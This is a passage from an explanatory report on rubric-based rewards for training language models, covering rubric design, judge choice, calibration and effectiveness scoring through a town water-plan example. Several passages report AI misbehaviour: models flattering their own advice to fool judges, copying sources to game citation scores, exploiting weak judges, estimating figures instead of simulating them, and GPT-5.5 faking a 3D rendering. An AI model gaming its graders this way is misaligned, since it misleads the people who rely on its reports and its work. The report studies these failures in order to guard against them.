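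Each refinement helped, but most of the improvement came from training with a strong model's first attempt at a rubric. Training that began with supervised learning on high-scoring answers reached a final score of 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2. Li and colleagues also regenerated the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, which raised the HealthBench score after training from 47.7 to 62.1. Some of these gains may have occurred because the test emphasizes completeness, which a long list of things to mention also rewards.

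Shen and colleagues add items only where the existing ones fail to separate answers. Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, works as follows:

1. A model reads the question and eight sample answers and proposes a rubric.
2. If more than two of the answers meet an item, the model splits it into finer ones.
3. A filter discards items that favour a weak model's answer over a strong model's.
4. Another filter discards items that repeat existing ones.
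5. The process stops after the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

On average, rubrics grew from 7.4 items to about 20. Shen and colleagues tested them on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a difficult question. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric and only 42.9% with a rubric it wrote from the question alone, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 66.8% when it saw sample answers before writing the rubric, and to 73.3% with the full method.

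The result depended heavily on the sample answers. Accuracy fell to 62.3% when all of them came from GPT-4o, rather than half coming from Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that the town should collect plans from several models before writing the rubric.

Shen and colleagues also explain why adding items eventually stops helping. If all items are equally informative and equally correlated, the probability of picking the wrong answer is at most

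exp(−(μ²/2σ²) · m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ))

where m is the number of items, μ measures how strongly an item points to the better answer, σ² is its noise and ρ is the correlation between the noise in different items. The fraction with m in it acts as the effective number of items. With uncorrelated items, going from 7 to 20 raises it from 7 to 20. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises only from 1.75 to 1.9, and it can never exceed 2. Thirty overlapping items may therefore be worth little more than a few distinct ones.

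Better rubrics also improved training, though by a smaller margin. On BiGGen Bench, a test of varied open-ended tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% before training, 79.2% after training with ordinary generated rubrics and 82.8% after training with the full method.

The filter in step 3 assumes that the stronger model gives the better answer. Shen and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail where people value caution or brevity, and advise switching the filter off in those cases. It could fail, for example, on an item that requires pumping to stop when the stream falls, if the weaker model writes the more cautious plan.

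### Who sets the weights

In HealthBench, the physicians' rubrics included point values. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model chose the categories and the researchers chose the weight for each. Weights chosen by a language model have had mixed results. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, compared with equal weights, such weights improved GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 72.4%, but policies trained with them did slightly worse on BiGGen Bench.

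Shen and colleagues got their best results by calculating the weights from the correlations between items, which requires no human labels. Items that tend to get the same mark receive less weight. The two originality items in the water rubric will often get the same mark, since a plan that uses an unexpected resource probably contains an uncommon measure. If they always agreed, each would have about 0.71 times the weight of an independent item, so the pair would count about 1.4 times as much as one independent item instead of twice as much. This corrects for repetition but doesn't determine how much weight the council should give a farmer's water relative to a household's bill.

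People who can't express such a judgment as a number may still be able to choose between two plans. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses such choices to narrow down the weights. Suppose only effectiveness and impact on stakeholders matter, and their weights add up to 1. If the council prefers a plan that scores 0.5 on effectiveness and 0.9 on impact to one that scores 0.9 and 0.5, the weight of impact must be more than one half. If it also prefers a plan that scores 0.8 and 0.4 to one that scores 0.4 and 0.6, the weight of impact must be less than two thirds.

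Sometimes no weights fit all the choices. Then either the council has been inconsistent or a weighted sum can't represent its views, and learning this before training is useful. The method also shows how much remains undecided, because any weight between one half and two thirds fits the two choices above. Who makes the comparisons is a political question, and farmers and gardeners would probably choose differently from each other.

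### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before training describes the answers its author expected, but training changes the answers. Some items stop distinguishing better answers from worse ones because every answer now meets them, and new faults appear that no item covers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) mentions models that learned to praise their own advice as highly relevant, which can fool a judge into agreeing.

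A rubric can also fail to reward new strengths. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide earns no more than one that adds an irrelevant remark about acids. They derive a bound on the resulting error in the policy update, and this bound increases with the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric.

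They find missing criteria by pairing answers from the current policy with answers from either the original model or the policy one step earlier. For each of eight pairs per prompt, a language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted items. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new items, which they add to the rubric before updating the policy. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the last column is the score on human-written rubrics for prompts outside the training set.

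| Training | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 55.4 |
| Overall mark | 42.2% | 26.9% | 58.8 |
| Fixed generated rubrics | 39.5% | 28.2% | 58.8 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 61.0 |
| Human rubrics plus items from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 62.9 |
| Human rubrics plus items from pairs (original model) | 54.0% | 31.5% | 62.7 |
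| Human rubrics plus items from pairs (previous step) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 63.2 |

Updating the rubric raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to as much as 55.0%. However, most of the improvement over the untrained model disappears after adjustment for length, so the trained models won largely by writing longer answers. On unseen prompts, the new items added about two points, and items derived from single answers added nearly as much. Rezaei and colleagues have stronger evidence for updating a rubric than for deriving the new items from pairs of answers.

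Shao and colleagues also change the rubrics while training their model, DR Tulu. Each question starts with criteria based on a web search, and these stay in place throughout. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads the model's answers and the material the model found, then adds positive criteria for useful discoveries and negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score. After scoring the answers, the program deletes any added criteria on which all answers got the same score. It ranks the remaining added criteria by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only the top ones.

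Updating the rubrics during training raised scores by up to 2 points on average over using only the initial rubrics, and the gap widened as training went on. The final model averaged 65.6 on four tests, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning, so the updates account for only a modest part of the improvement. They don't require a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 using the GPT models.

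Ranking items by spread puts a rare but serious fault below a common difference in style. If a share p of the answers meets a yes-or-no item, the item's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the answers meet it and 0.33 when seven out of eight do. In the water task, the limit on groundwater should therefore be a permanent item, even after most plans stay within it.

A changing rubric also makes the reward a poor measure of progress. A steady reward of 0.6 may mean that the policy has stopped improving, or that it is improving as fast as the items get harder. To tell which, the designer needs some fixed criteria that are not used in training.

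## Choosing the judge and measuring its errors

A good rubric still produces bad scores if the judge applies it badly. The designer has to decide whether the judge will be a person, a separate model, or the policy itself. The designer also has to decide whether the judge will mark the criteria separately or all together, and whether it will score each answer alone or compare answers.

A hydrologist may judge a pumping limit better than any model, but people can't judge fast enough for training. Bhattarai and colleagues needed 2,048 judgments per training step, which would take one person 34 hours at a minute each. People also disagree with each other. *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* (2025) found that yes-or-no verdicts on whether a text is "slop" (low-quality AI writing) vary from person to person. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite expert agreement of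 about 0.6 on creative writing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Language models are faster and cheaper than people, but they have biases. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* warns that a model may favour an answer for its position in the prompt, its length or its resemblance to the model's own writing. It may also overuse certain scores, and it judges poorly on problems it can't solve itself. A bias that shifts every answer's score equally cancels out in GRPO, but a preference for long answers doesn't, because the answers differ in length. The practical arrangement is to have a model score the training answers and have people label a sample to measure how often the model is wrong.

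The other choices determine how often the judge has to run. These are the figures for a group of 8 plans and the town's rubric of 8 items:

| How the judge works | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| Scores each plan once, using the whole rubric | 8 |
| Scores each plan on each item | 64 |
| Compares one plan with each of the others | 7 |
| Compares every pair of plans | 28 |
| Compares every pair on each item | 224 |

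Running each comparison in both orders, to counter position bias, doubles the last three figures.

### One overall verdict or one per criterion

An overall verdict takes little compute, and it worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, perhaps because the judge can account for how the criteria interact. But the score then depends on the judge's own weighting of the criteria, which may balance farmers against households differently from one plan to the next.

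Motwani and colleagues argue that an overall verdict also carries very little information about any one criterion. Suppose the aim is to make plans more original, and the judge compares two plans that differ in originality by Δ. If it considers only originality, it prefers the first plan with probability

p = σ(βΔ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and β is the judge's sensitivity to differences. If it weighs K criteria equally, the probability becomes

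p = σ(β(Δ/K + Z))

where Z is the contribution of all the other criteria. A change in originality now shifts the verdict only 1/K as much. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an observation can reveal an unknown quantity, depends on the square of that shift, so it falls to roughly 1/K². With the town's four criteria, an overall comparison carries about a sixteenth as much information about originality as a comparison on originality alone.

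The other criteria can also reverse the verdict. If one plan is ahead by 0.4 on originality but behind by 0.2 on each of the other three criteria, its overall difference is (0.4 − 0.6)/4 = −0.05. An overall judge will slightly favor the less original plan, and the verdict gives the policy no signal that the first plan was stronger on originality.

The 1/K² result assumes that preferences follow the formula above (the Bradley–Terry model), that the judge is equally sensitive in both kinds of comparison, and that neither verdict is close to certain. The calculation also holds Z fixed, which favours the overall judge, since you can't tell from a single verdict how much of it came from Z.

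The advantage is smaller when both methods use the same number of runs. Judging four criteria separately takes four runs, and four independent overall comparisons would carry a quarter as much information about originality as one comparison on originality alone. The advantage is therefore a factor of K rather than K². If the reward is just the equally weighted sum, the advantage disappears, because under the same assumptions four separate verdicts carry about as much information about the average difference as four overall ones. Separate judging then helps only if the judge is more accurate on narrow questions, as Mu and colleagues observed, or if the designer wants to see and adjust individual criteria.

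Motwani and colleagues tested separate judging as part of a larger method. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair among eight answers on one criterion at a time, and an answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. They chose 100 steps because training on a single criterion improved overall story quality only until about that point. After that, overall quality declined even though performance on the criterion kept improving.

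The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The fiction column gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won against the untrained one, with GPT-5.2 as judge.

| Training signal | Fiction wins | HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, whole rubric from the start | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Comparisons, whole rubric from the start | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Absolute scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 13.4% |
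| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Three professional annotators, who each made 500 comparisons, preferred the fully trained model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that training improved the stories, but weaker evidence for the 1/K² argument, because no run isolates the effect of judging one criterion at a time. On fiction, most of the gain came from using comparisons. Adding the criteria gradually changed the result by about four points, and changing their order alone moved it between 73.9% and 81.0%.

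On HealthBench, absolute scores did almost as well as comparisons. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the medical criteria being easier to check. It is fairly clear whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, while the clarity of a story's plot is a matter of degree.

### Absolute scores or comparisons

A judge needs a stable idea of what 0.7 means to score a plan 0.7 for originality, but not to pick the more original of two plans. The two approaches can disagree. When Claude Opus 4.5 evaluated Motwani and colleagues' trained model on another writing test, it gave the model a slightly lower rubric score than the untrained one, 40.0 against 40.8, but preferred its stories in 59.2% of comparisons.

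Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, base the criteria themselves on the comparison:

1. A judge model lists the substantive differences between two answers.
2. It turns them into weighted criteria, following a written guide to what matters and which failures are unacceptable.
3. On each criterion, it scores the first answer against the second from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better).
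4. A program computes the weighted average.

In training, the judge compares each answer with one randomly chosen answer from the group, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the group's size. Separate checks cover properties of each answer such as length and format.

On four tests of how well judges pick the better answer, this method averaged 89.4%, compared with 86.1% when the same model scored answers one at a time. The advantage was 6.1 percentage points on a set of Chinese users' preferences but only 0.7 on JudgeBench. When the judge didn't list the differences first, the average was 87.5%.

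Jia and colleagues then trained one of Alibaba's internal models with three kinds of reward. Its average score over five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 when the rubric method scored single answers and 71.3 when it compared two answers. JudgeMark-v2 accounts for about 2.1 of the 2.9 points that comparisons gained over the conventional reward model, and the EQ-Bench score fell slightly. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of each 48-minute training step. The experiment covered only this one model. A judge that sees both answers may also form a preference first and then choose criteria to justify it.

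Comparing two answers also can't reveal a fault they share. If two plans would both dry out the stream, they don't differ on that point, so it may never become a criterion. For the town, it makes sense to give each plan absolute scores on the budget and the pumping limit, because an engineer's figures can show whether it meets them, and to compare plans on originality.

### A separate judge or the policy itself

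A separate judge takes up memory and computing time, and the policy often has to wait for it. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) let the policy judge its own answers instead. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' rubrics. At each step, the current version of the model wrote four answers per prompt and graded each answer with a separate call for each criterion. The rubrics averaged 11 criteria, so each prompt needed about 44 grading calls.

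The table shows scores on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen copy of itself as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with its current version as judge | 0.486 |
| The same, with more random sampling of verdicts | 0.500 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 0.462 |

Self-judging needed 32 graphics processors instead of 64 and shortened each step by 25% to 35%. Ye and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with physicians' and found that its judging improved slightly during training, although the changes to its weights could have made it a worse judge. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did better when they also trained it to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts, but this extra training made the larger model worse.

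The trained model's answers became longer and less readable, and the experiments cover only medicine, where physicians had already written precise criteria. Self-judging is harder to justify for the town's originality items, because there are no comparable expert verdicts to check the model against. A policy trained against a weak judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, even when the policy is its own judge.

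Motwani and colleagues give a formula for how much a judge can teach a policy. Take two random answers to the same prompt and keep the one the judge prefers. The expected gain in quality over a single random answer is

gain = μ × ν

where μ is the average difference in quality between two answers, and ν is the judge's accuracy in picking the better one, minus one half. (The accuracy counts pairs with large differences more heavily.) If two plans differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In an idealized version of training with comparisons, a small update improves the policy in proportion to this gain. The gain is zero if the answers are equally good or the judge is only guessing. If the judge tends to prefer the worse answer, it is negative, and training makes the policy worse.

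### When judges prefer AI text to expert writing

Meta's researchers found signs of this last problem in scientific writing. They published the work in a September 2026 blog post, covered in Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), and in a full paper in October, Li, Jin and colleagues' *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They removed one section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from each of a set of good computer science papers and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges compared the two versions in both orders and preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge.

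Adding rubrics made the result more lopsided. GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for generating a rubric for each missing section, and with these rubrics the AI version scored higher every time. The Meta team's first rubrics were mostly lists of the paper's claims, methods and results. They rewarded sections that restated the whole paper and penalized authors for deliberately leaving things out.

The team then fitted the rubrics to the experts' writing:

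1. A model reads a paper with one section missing and writes a rubric for that section, following general instructions.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the original section and an AI version.
3. Another model sees the difference between the scores and the cases where the AI version won. It revises the general instructions to favour the original for reasons of quality, not superficial signs of human authorship.
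4. After several rounds, the team keeps the instructions that gave the originals the largest lead.

The rubrics were fitted on eight papers and checked on five, using only 52 sections in total. On the five papers, the original sections scored 4.2 points below the AI versions before fitting and 2.76 points above them afterward. The new rubrics favored selective, concise sections that kept to their purpose.

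The method assumes that the published section is the better one. It could also produce rubrics that only detect human authorship. To test for this, Meta's researchers compared AI sections with originals from papers of different quality. The originals outscored GPT-5.6's sections by 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium-quality ones and 0.37 for low-quality ones. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, there would be no reason for this gap to grow with paper quality, so they seem to measure at least some real quality.

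Some judges remained inadequate even with better rubrics. With fitted rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model still ranked AI writing above human writing, while stronger judges ranked the human writing higher.

Rewards from the fitted rubrics raised a model of the same size from 8.1 to 9.6 on paper sections, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 on Wikipedia articles, on a scale where the human originals score 10. The final judge was GPT-5.6, which had not supplied the training rewards. Humans made only 38 blind comparisons, all by the researchers themselves. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on story continuations. These results show that training improved the writing, but not that it matched the experts'.

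The rubric judge also missed overly long sentences, though sentence length is easy to measure. After training, the model's story sentences averaged 27 words, against 17 in the human originals. Adding a program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation brought the average down to about 20 without changing the rubric score. A program should score whatever it can measure exactly, leaving the rest to the judge.

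### Testing a judge before training

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) lists calibrating the judge among the design choices that affect the quality of a rubric reward. The following procedure calibrates the town's judge before training starts.

1. **Collect a varied set of plans.** They should come from the policy and from several other models, and they should include plans that fail each item. The set also needs pairs with a known order. An existing example is LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written passages paired with expert-edited versions, which *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses to train reward models. For the town, an engineer could take a good plan and delete only its pumping limit.

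2. **Get expert labels for each item.** At least two experts should label each plan independently, without knowing who wrote it. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, follows this approach. Scientists receive three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own paper in random order, and their verdicts show whether rubrics written beforehand capture what they care about. Where the town's experts disagree with each other, the item probably needs rewriting.

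3. **Run the judge as it will run in training.** The prompt, the background facts and the sampling settings should all be the same.

4. **Count false credits and false refusals separately.** A false credit is a mark for an item the plan doesn't meet, and a false refusal is a missing mark for an item it does meet.

5. **Test paraphrases.** Rewrite each plan to be shorter, longer or plainer without changing its content, and add empty praise such as "this highly innovative plan". None of these changes should affect the score.

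6. **Add a judge from another model family.** Experts should look first at the cases where the two judges disagree.

Step 4 matters because a judge can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. Suppose 80 out of 100 plans meet the groundwater item. One judge passes every plan on this item, while another fails all 20 plans that don't meet it and 20 that do. Both are right 80% of the time, but the first judge's scores can't be used to tell which plans meet the item.

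If c is the share of failing plans that wrongly get the mark and r is the share of good plans that wrongly miss it, then the average difference in score between a good and a failing plan is

1 − c − r

This is zero for the first judge and 0.75 for the second. False credits need particular attention when the policy can easily produce what earns them, such as a sentence promising to protect the stream.

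Ye and colleagues' results suggest that weaker judges give more false credits. The same answers from Qwen3-32B scored 0.288 when the model graded them itself, 0.250 when the stronger Kimi K2 did, and 0.147 with GPT-4.1, the judge that agreed best with physicians. Their measure of agreement averages performance on met and unmet items, so it would reveal a judge that marks every item as met, but it doesn't count false credits separately from credits wrongly withheld.

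The test needs enough failing plans. If the judge gives no false credits on 20 of them, its true false-credit rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If a failure is serious but rare, the engineer may have to write extra examples of it.

Agreement between judges from different model families doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Using Meta's fitted rubrics, both a Meta judge and GPT-5.6 scored the expert originals higher, so the result didn't depend on one model. But at the start, Claude and GPT-5.6 had both preferred the AI sections. Experts should therefore check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree.

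If the judge fails on an item, the designer can reword it, supply more background facts, have a program check it, or ask for a comparison instead of a score. The designer has to test the judge again on fresh answers during training, because a judge that can assess early answers may be unable to assess later ones.

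## Scoring effectiveness

Experts can tell whether a judge has read a plan correctly, but they too can only predict whether the plan will work until someone carries it out. "Working" could mean that the leak repairs in plan B save as much water as planned, or that the taps run next August. Here, effectiveness means the share of the summer shortage that a plan would eliminate if the town carried it out as written, allowing for how households and farms would probably respond.

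Stronger evidence for such a number usually costs more and takes longer to get, as three studies illustrate. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) had experts compare AI systems' work with that of professionals. Sun, Han and colleagues (*Agents' Last Exam*, 2026) ran AI agents on professional computer work and scored the resulting files. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) paid researchers to carry out research ideas. The table goes from the weakest evidence to the strongest, and its figures for comparisons and test environments come from these studies.

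| Evidence | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's opinion of the plan | One run of a model | Seconds |
| Comparison with an expert's product | About 7 hours of expert work for the product, then over an hour per comparison | Days |
| Simulation | Building and checking it once, then little per plan | Weeks to build, often seconds to run |
| Execution in a test environment | $3–10 per run for computer work, about $2,900 per research idea | Minutes to three months |
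| Outcome in the world | The whole cost of the plan, here up to 2 million euros | At least one summer |

This order is only a rule of thumb. A simulation with a wrong assumption can be worse than an experienced engineer's opinion, and a rainy summer would make even a bad plan look successful.

Real outcomes are also impractical as a training reward. The town can carry out only one of its four plans, while GRPO needs a reward for every answer in the group. If each expert comparison took an hour, one of Bhattarai and colleagues' training steps would require about a year of full-time work from one person. Test runs at $3–10 each would cost $6,000 to $20,000 for the same step. Most training on open-ended tasks therefore has to use opinions or cheap simulations and check them occasionally against the stronger evidence.

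### Comparison with professionals' work

GDPval is a test from OpenAI that covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a report or a set of slides.

For the 220 public tasks, other experts from the same occupation saw the request and ranked the unlabelled products. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times per task and had three experts grade each sample, which made 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly 2,000 hours of work. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so the grading was not perfectly blind.

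Experts' preferences depend on more than effectiveness. Models lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions, but experts also considered layout and style. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work and formatting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Part of that gain may have come from fixing errors, but the prompt also removed black squares that had appeared in more than half of the model's PDFs.

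In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's product in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the latest available scores on the original test, from April 2026: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Comparing a model's work with a fixed human product becomes less useful as models improve. GDPval-AA, a variant of the test, gives models Elo ratings, as in chess. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 was rated 1,760 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1,494. Under the standard Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 82% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 does at least as well as professionals on most tasks. A reward based on beating the professional would therefore miss much of the difference between two good answers.

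High scores on GDPval also don't carry over to all paid work. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI work on freelance projects, such as 3D design, architecture and video, with professionals' work and decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of the projects and Fable 5 on 15.8%. One difference is that GDPval supplies the full context of each task and leaves out work that needs special software or talking to people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models tried actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

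Even a finished product can mislead a judge that looks only at its appearance. The news site The Decoder describes a freelance project in which GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D object. An evaluator could discover this only by inspecting the 3D model's geometry.

### Programs that score finished work

Agents' Last Exam avoids most human grading by using programs to check the files that agents produce. It contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, drawn largely from projects that experts had already completed. An agent works on a virtual computer with the professional software installed and saves its results in an output folder. A program then compares them with reference files that the agent can't open and returns a score from 0 to 1. The program needs no AI judge for 93.2% of the published task types. For the rest, a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and the program combines the answers.

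Sun and colleagues compose a task's score in four ways:

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and score | Failing a condition gives 0; otherwise quality determines the score | No collision in machining, then accuracy of the part |
| Weighted rubric | Several measurements, each multiplied by a weight and added up | Shares of a part's surface within two tolerances |
| Checklist average | The share of independent yes-or-no questions answered "yes" | Whether a rebuilt video game has the right characters and map |
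| File-by-file average | Each file gets a score against its reference, and the program takes the mean | A folder of files with a matching reference folder |

The machining task combines a gate with a weighted rubric. The agent writes instructions for a computer-controlled machine that cuts a part out of a block of material. The scoring program first checks whether the tool would hit something or gouge the part. If so, the score is 0. Otherwise, the program simulates the cutting and compares 10,000 points on the resulting surface with the reference part:

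score = 0.70 × (share within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

A point within 0.3 mm counts in both shares and earns full credit, while a point that is 1 mm off earns 0.3. If 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 95% are within 2.0 mm, the score is 0.56 + 0.285 = 0.845. A collision makes the score 0, even if the simulated part matches the reference exactly. This is sensible because accuracy doesn't make up for instructions that could wreck the machine.

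A gate can also hide progress. In a music task, an agent had to turn a recording into a printed score, a music file and a screenshot. The agent exported the music file, but Sun and colleagues could not confirm that it had produced the other two, so it got 0 and the program never assessed the notes.

Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's agent software Codex, earned full marks on 38.1% of tasks in the easiest tier and averaged 64.7%. In the hardest tier, it earned full marks on none but averaged 11.2%. Rewarding only full marks would have given the policy no signal on those tasks. OpenAI later reported scores of about 53% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46.9% for GPT-5.5. These are probably average scores, since GPT-5.5 had earned full marks on only 24% of all the tasks in Sun and colleagues' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the test among that model's record results.

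Automatic scoring limits which tasks the test can include. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no target to check, but accept a request to reproduce a specific existing game. An agent can choose its own method, but the result must match a reference. The town has no reference plan, so a program would have to calculate what each plan achieves.

### Research ideas before and after execution

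A high rating for a plan is of little use if highly rated plans work no better than others. Si and colleagues tested whether they do, using ideas for research on language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated written proposals by human researchers and by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals got higher ratings for novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness.

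For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, 19 from humans and 24 from the AI system. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Another group of experts then reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10:

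| Rating | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but with so few projects, that final difference is not statistically significant. These results are good evidence that the proposals' ratings exaggerated the AI ideas' advantage, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

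Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed small improvements, missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. Some AI ideas were also impractical. Six of them required human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out these six did not change the conclusions.

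A reward based on proposals alone would have favoured the AI ideas. However, an equal loss for every AI idea would not have changed the advantages within a group of AI ideas. The bigger problem is that ratings before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was even moderately negative. If the relationship is roughly linear, then

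expected advantage in outcome = ρ × advantage in proposal rating

where ρ is the correlation and both advantages are in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.2, a plan rated 1.5 standard deviations above its group would be only 0.3 above it in practice. A negative correlation would mean that training favoured the worse ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, though, an estimated correlation could easily be off by 0.2 or more.

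The result may not hold for newer models, or for fields where outcomes are easier to predict. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and an untried prompting method is less well understood than a leaking pipe. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past results to predict how well an idea will work, then using its predictions as the reward. For the town, these results could come from other towns that have drilled wells or repaired pipes.

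### Simulating the water plans

Suppose the town is short of 2,000 cubic metres of water a day in summer. A simple simulation adds up the water a plan would supply or save each day, divides the total by the shortage, and caps the score at 1.

| Plan | Assumption | Cubic metres per day | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wells | Four wells yield 450 each | 1,800 | 0.9 |
| B: repairs and tariff | Repairs save 900 and the tariff saves 500 | 1,400 | 0.7 |
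| C: wastewater swap | Farms give up 800 of fresh water | 800 | 0.4 |
| D: watering ban | Gardens use 1,500 and the ban stops 80% of it | 1,200 | 0.6 |

The assumptions have to come from the engineers' files, because a model that supplied its own could raise its score by assuming the wells would perform better. Something similar happened in a task from Agents' Last Exam, where an agent had to simulate the moulding of a plastic part but estimated some of the figures it reported instead of taking them from the simulation. It scored only 0.48 because the program compared its figures with a hidden reference.

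The assumption about the wells could easily be wrong. A well that yields 450 cubic metres on its own may yield much less when three others draw on the same groundwater. If the yield falls by half, plan A supplies only 900 cubic metres and drops from first place to third. This also reverses its effect on training, if the four plans form one GRPO group and effectiveness is the only criterion:

| Plan | Score | Advantage | Score with half the yield | Advantage with half the yield |
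|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1.39 | 0.45 | −0.73 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.28 | 0.7 | +1.36 |
| C | 0.4 | −1.39 | 0.4 | −1.15 |
| D | 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.6 | +0.52 |

Training makes plans for wells more likely under the original assumption but less likely under the lower yield. Even a much smaller error would change the order, since plan A falls behind plan B once each well yields less than 350 cubic metres, which is 22% below the estimate.

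Some larger errors do no harm. If the shortage were really 2,500 cubic metres, every score would fall by a fifth, but the advantages would stay the same. The engineers should therefore spend most of their effort on assumptions that affect some plans and not others, such as the yield of the wells or how many people would ignore a watering ban.

The engineers could also run the simulation under several assumptions and average the scores. If there is a probability p that the yield falls by half, plan A's expected score is 0.9 − 0.45p, which is above plan B's 0.7 if p is below 44%. Unless they have evidence that the wells would interfere with each other, plan A's score stays at 0.9. To test for interference, they would need to pump from at least two neighbouring wells through a dry month and put the measured yields into the simulation, since a trial with a single well would not show whether the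 wells affect each other.

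## Scoring originality

Plan C ranks last on effectiveness because its wastewater swap would close only 40% of the shortage. But it earns credit for originality under the town's rubric because it is the plan the fewest people would think of.

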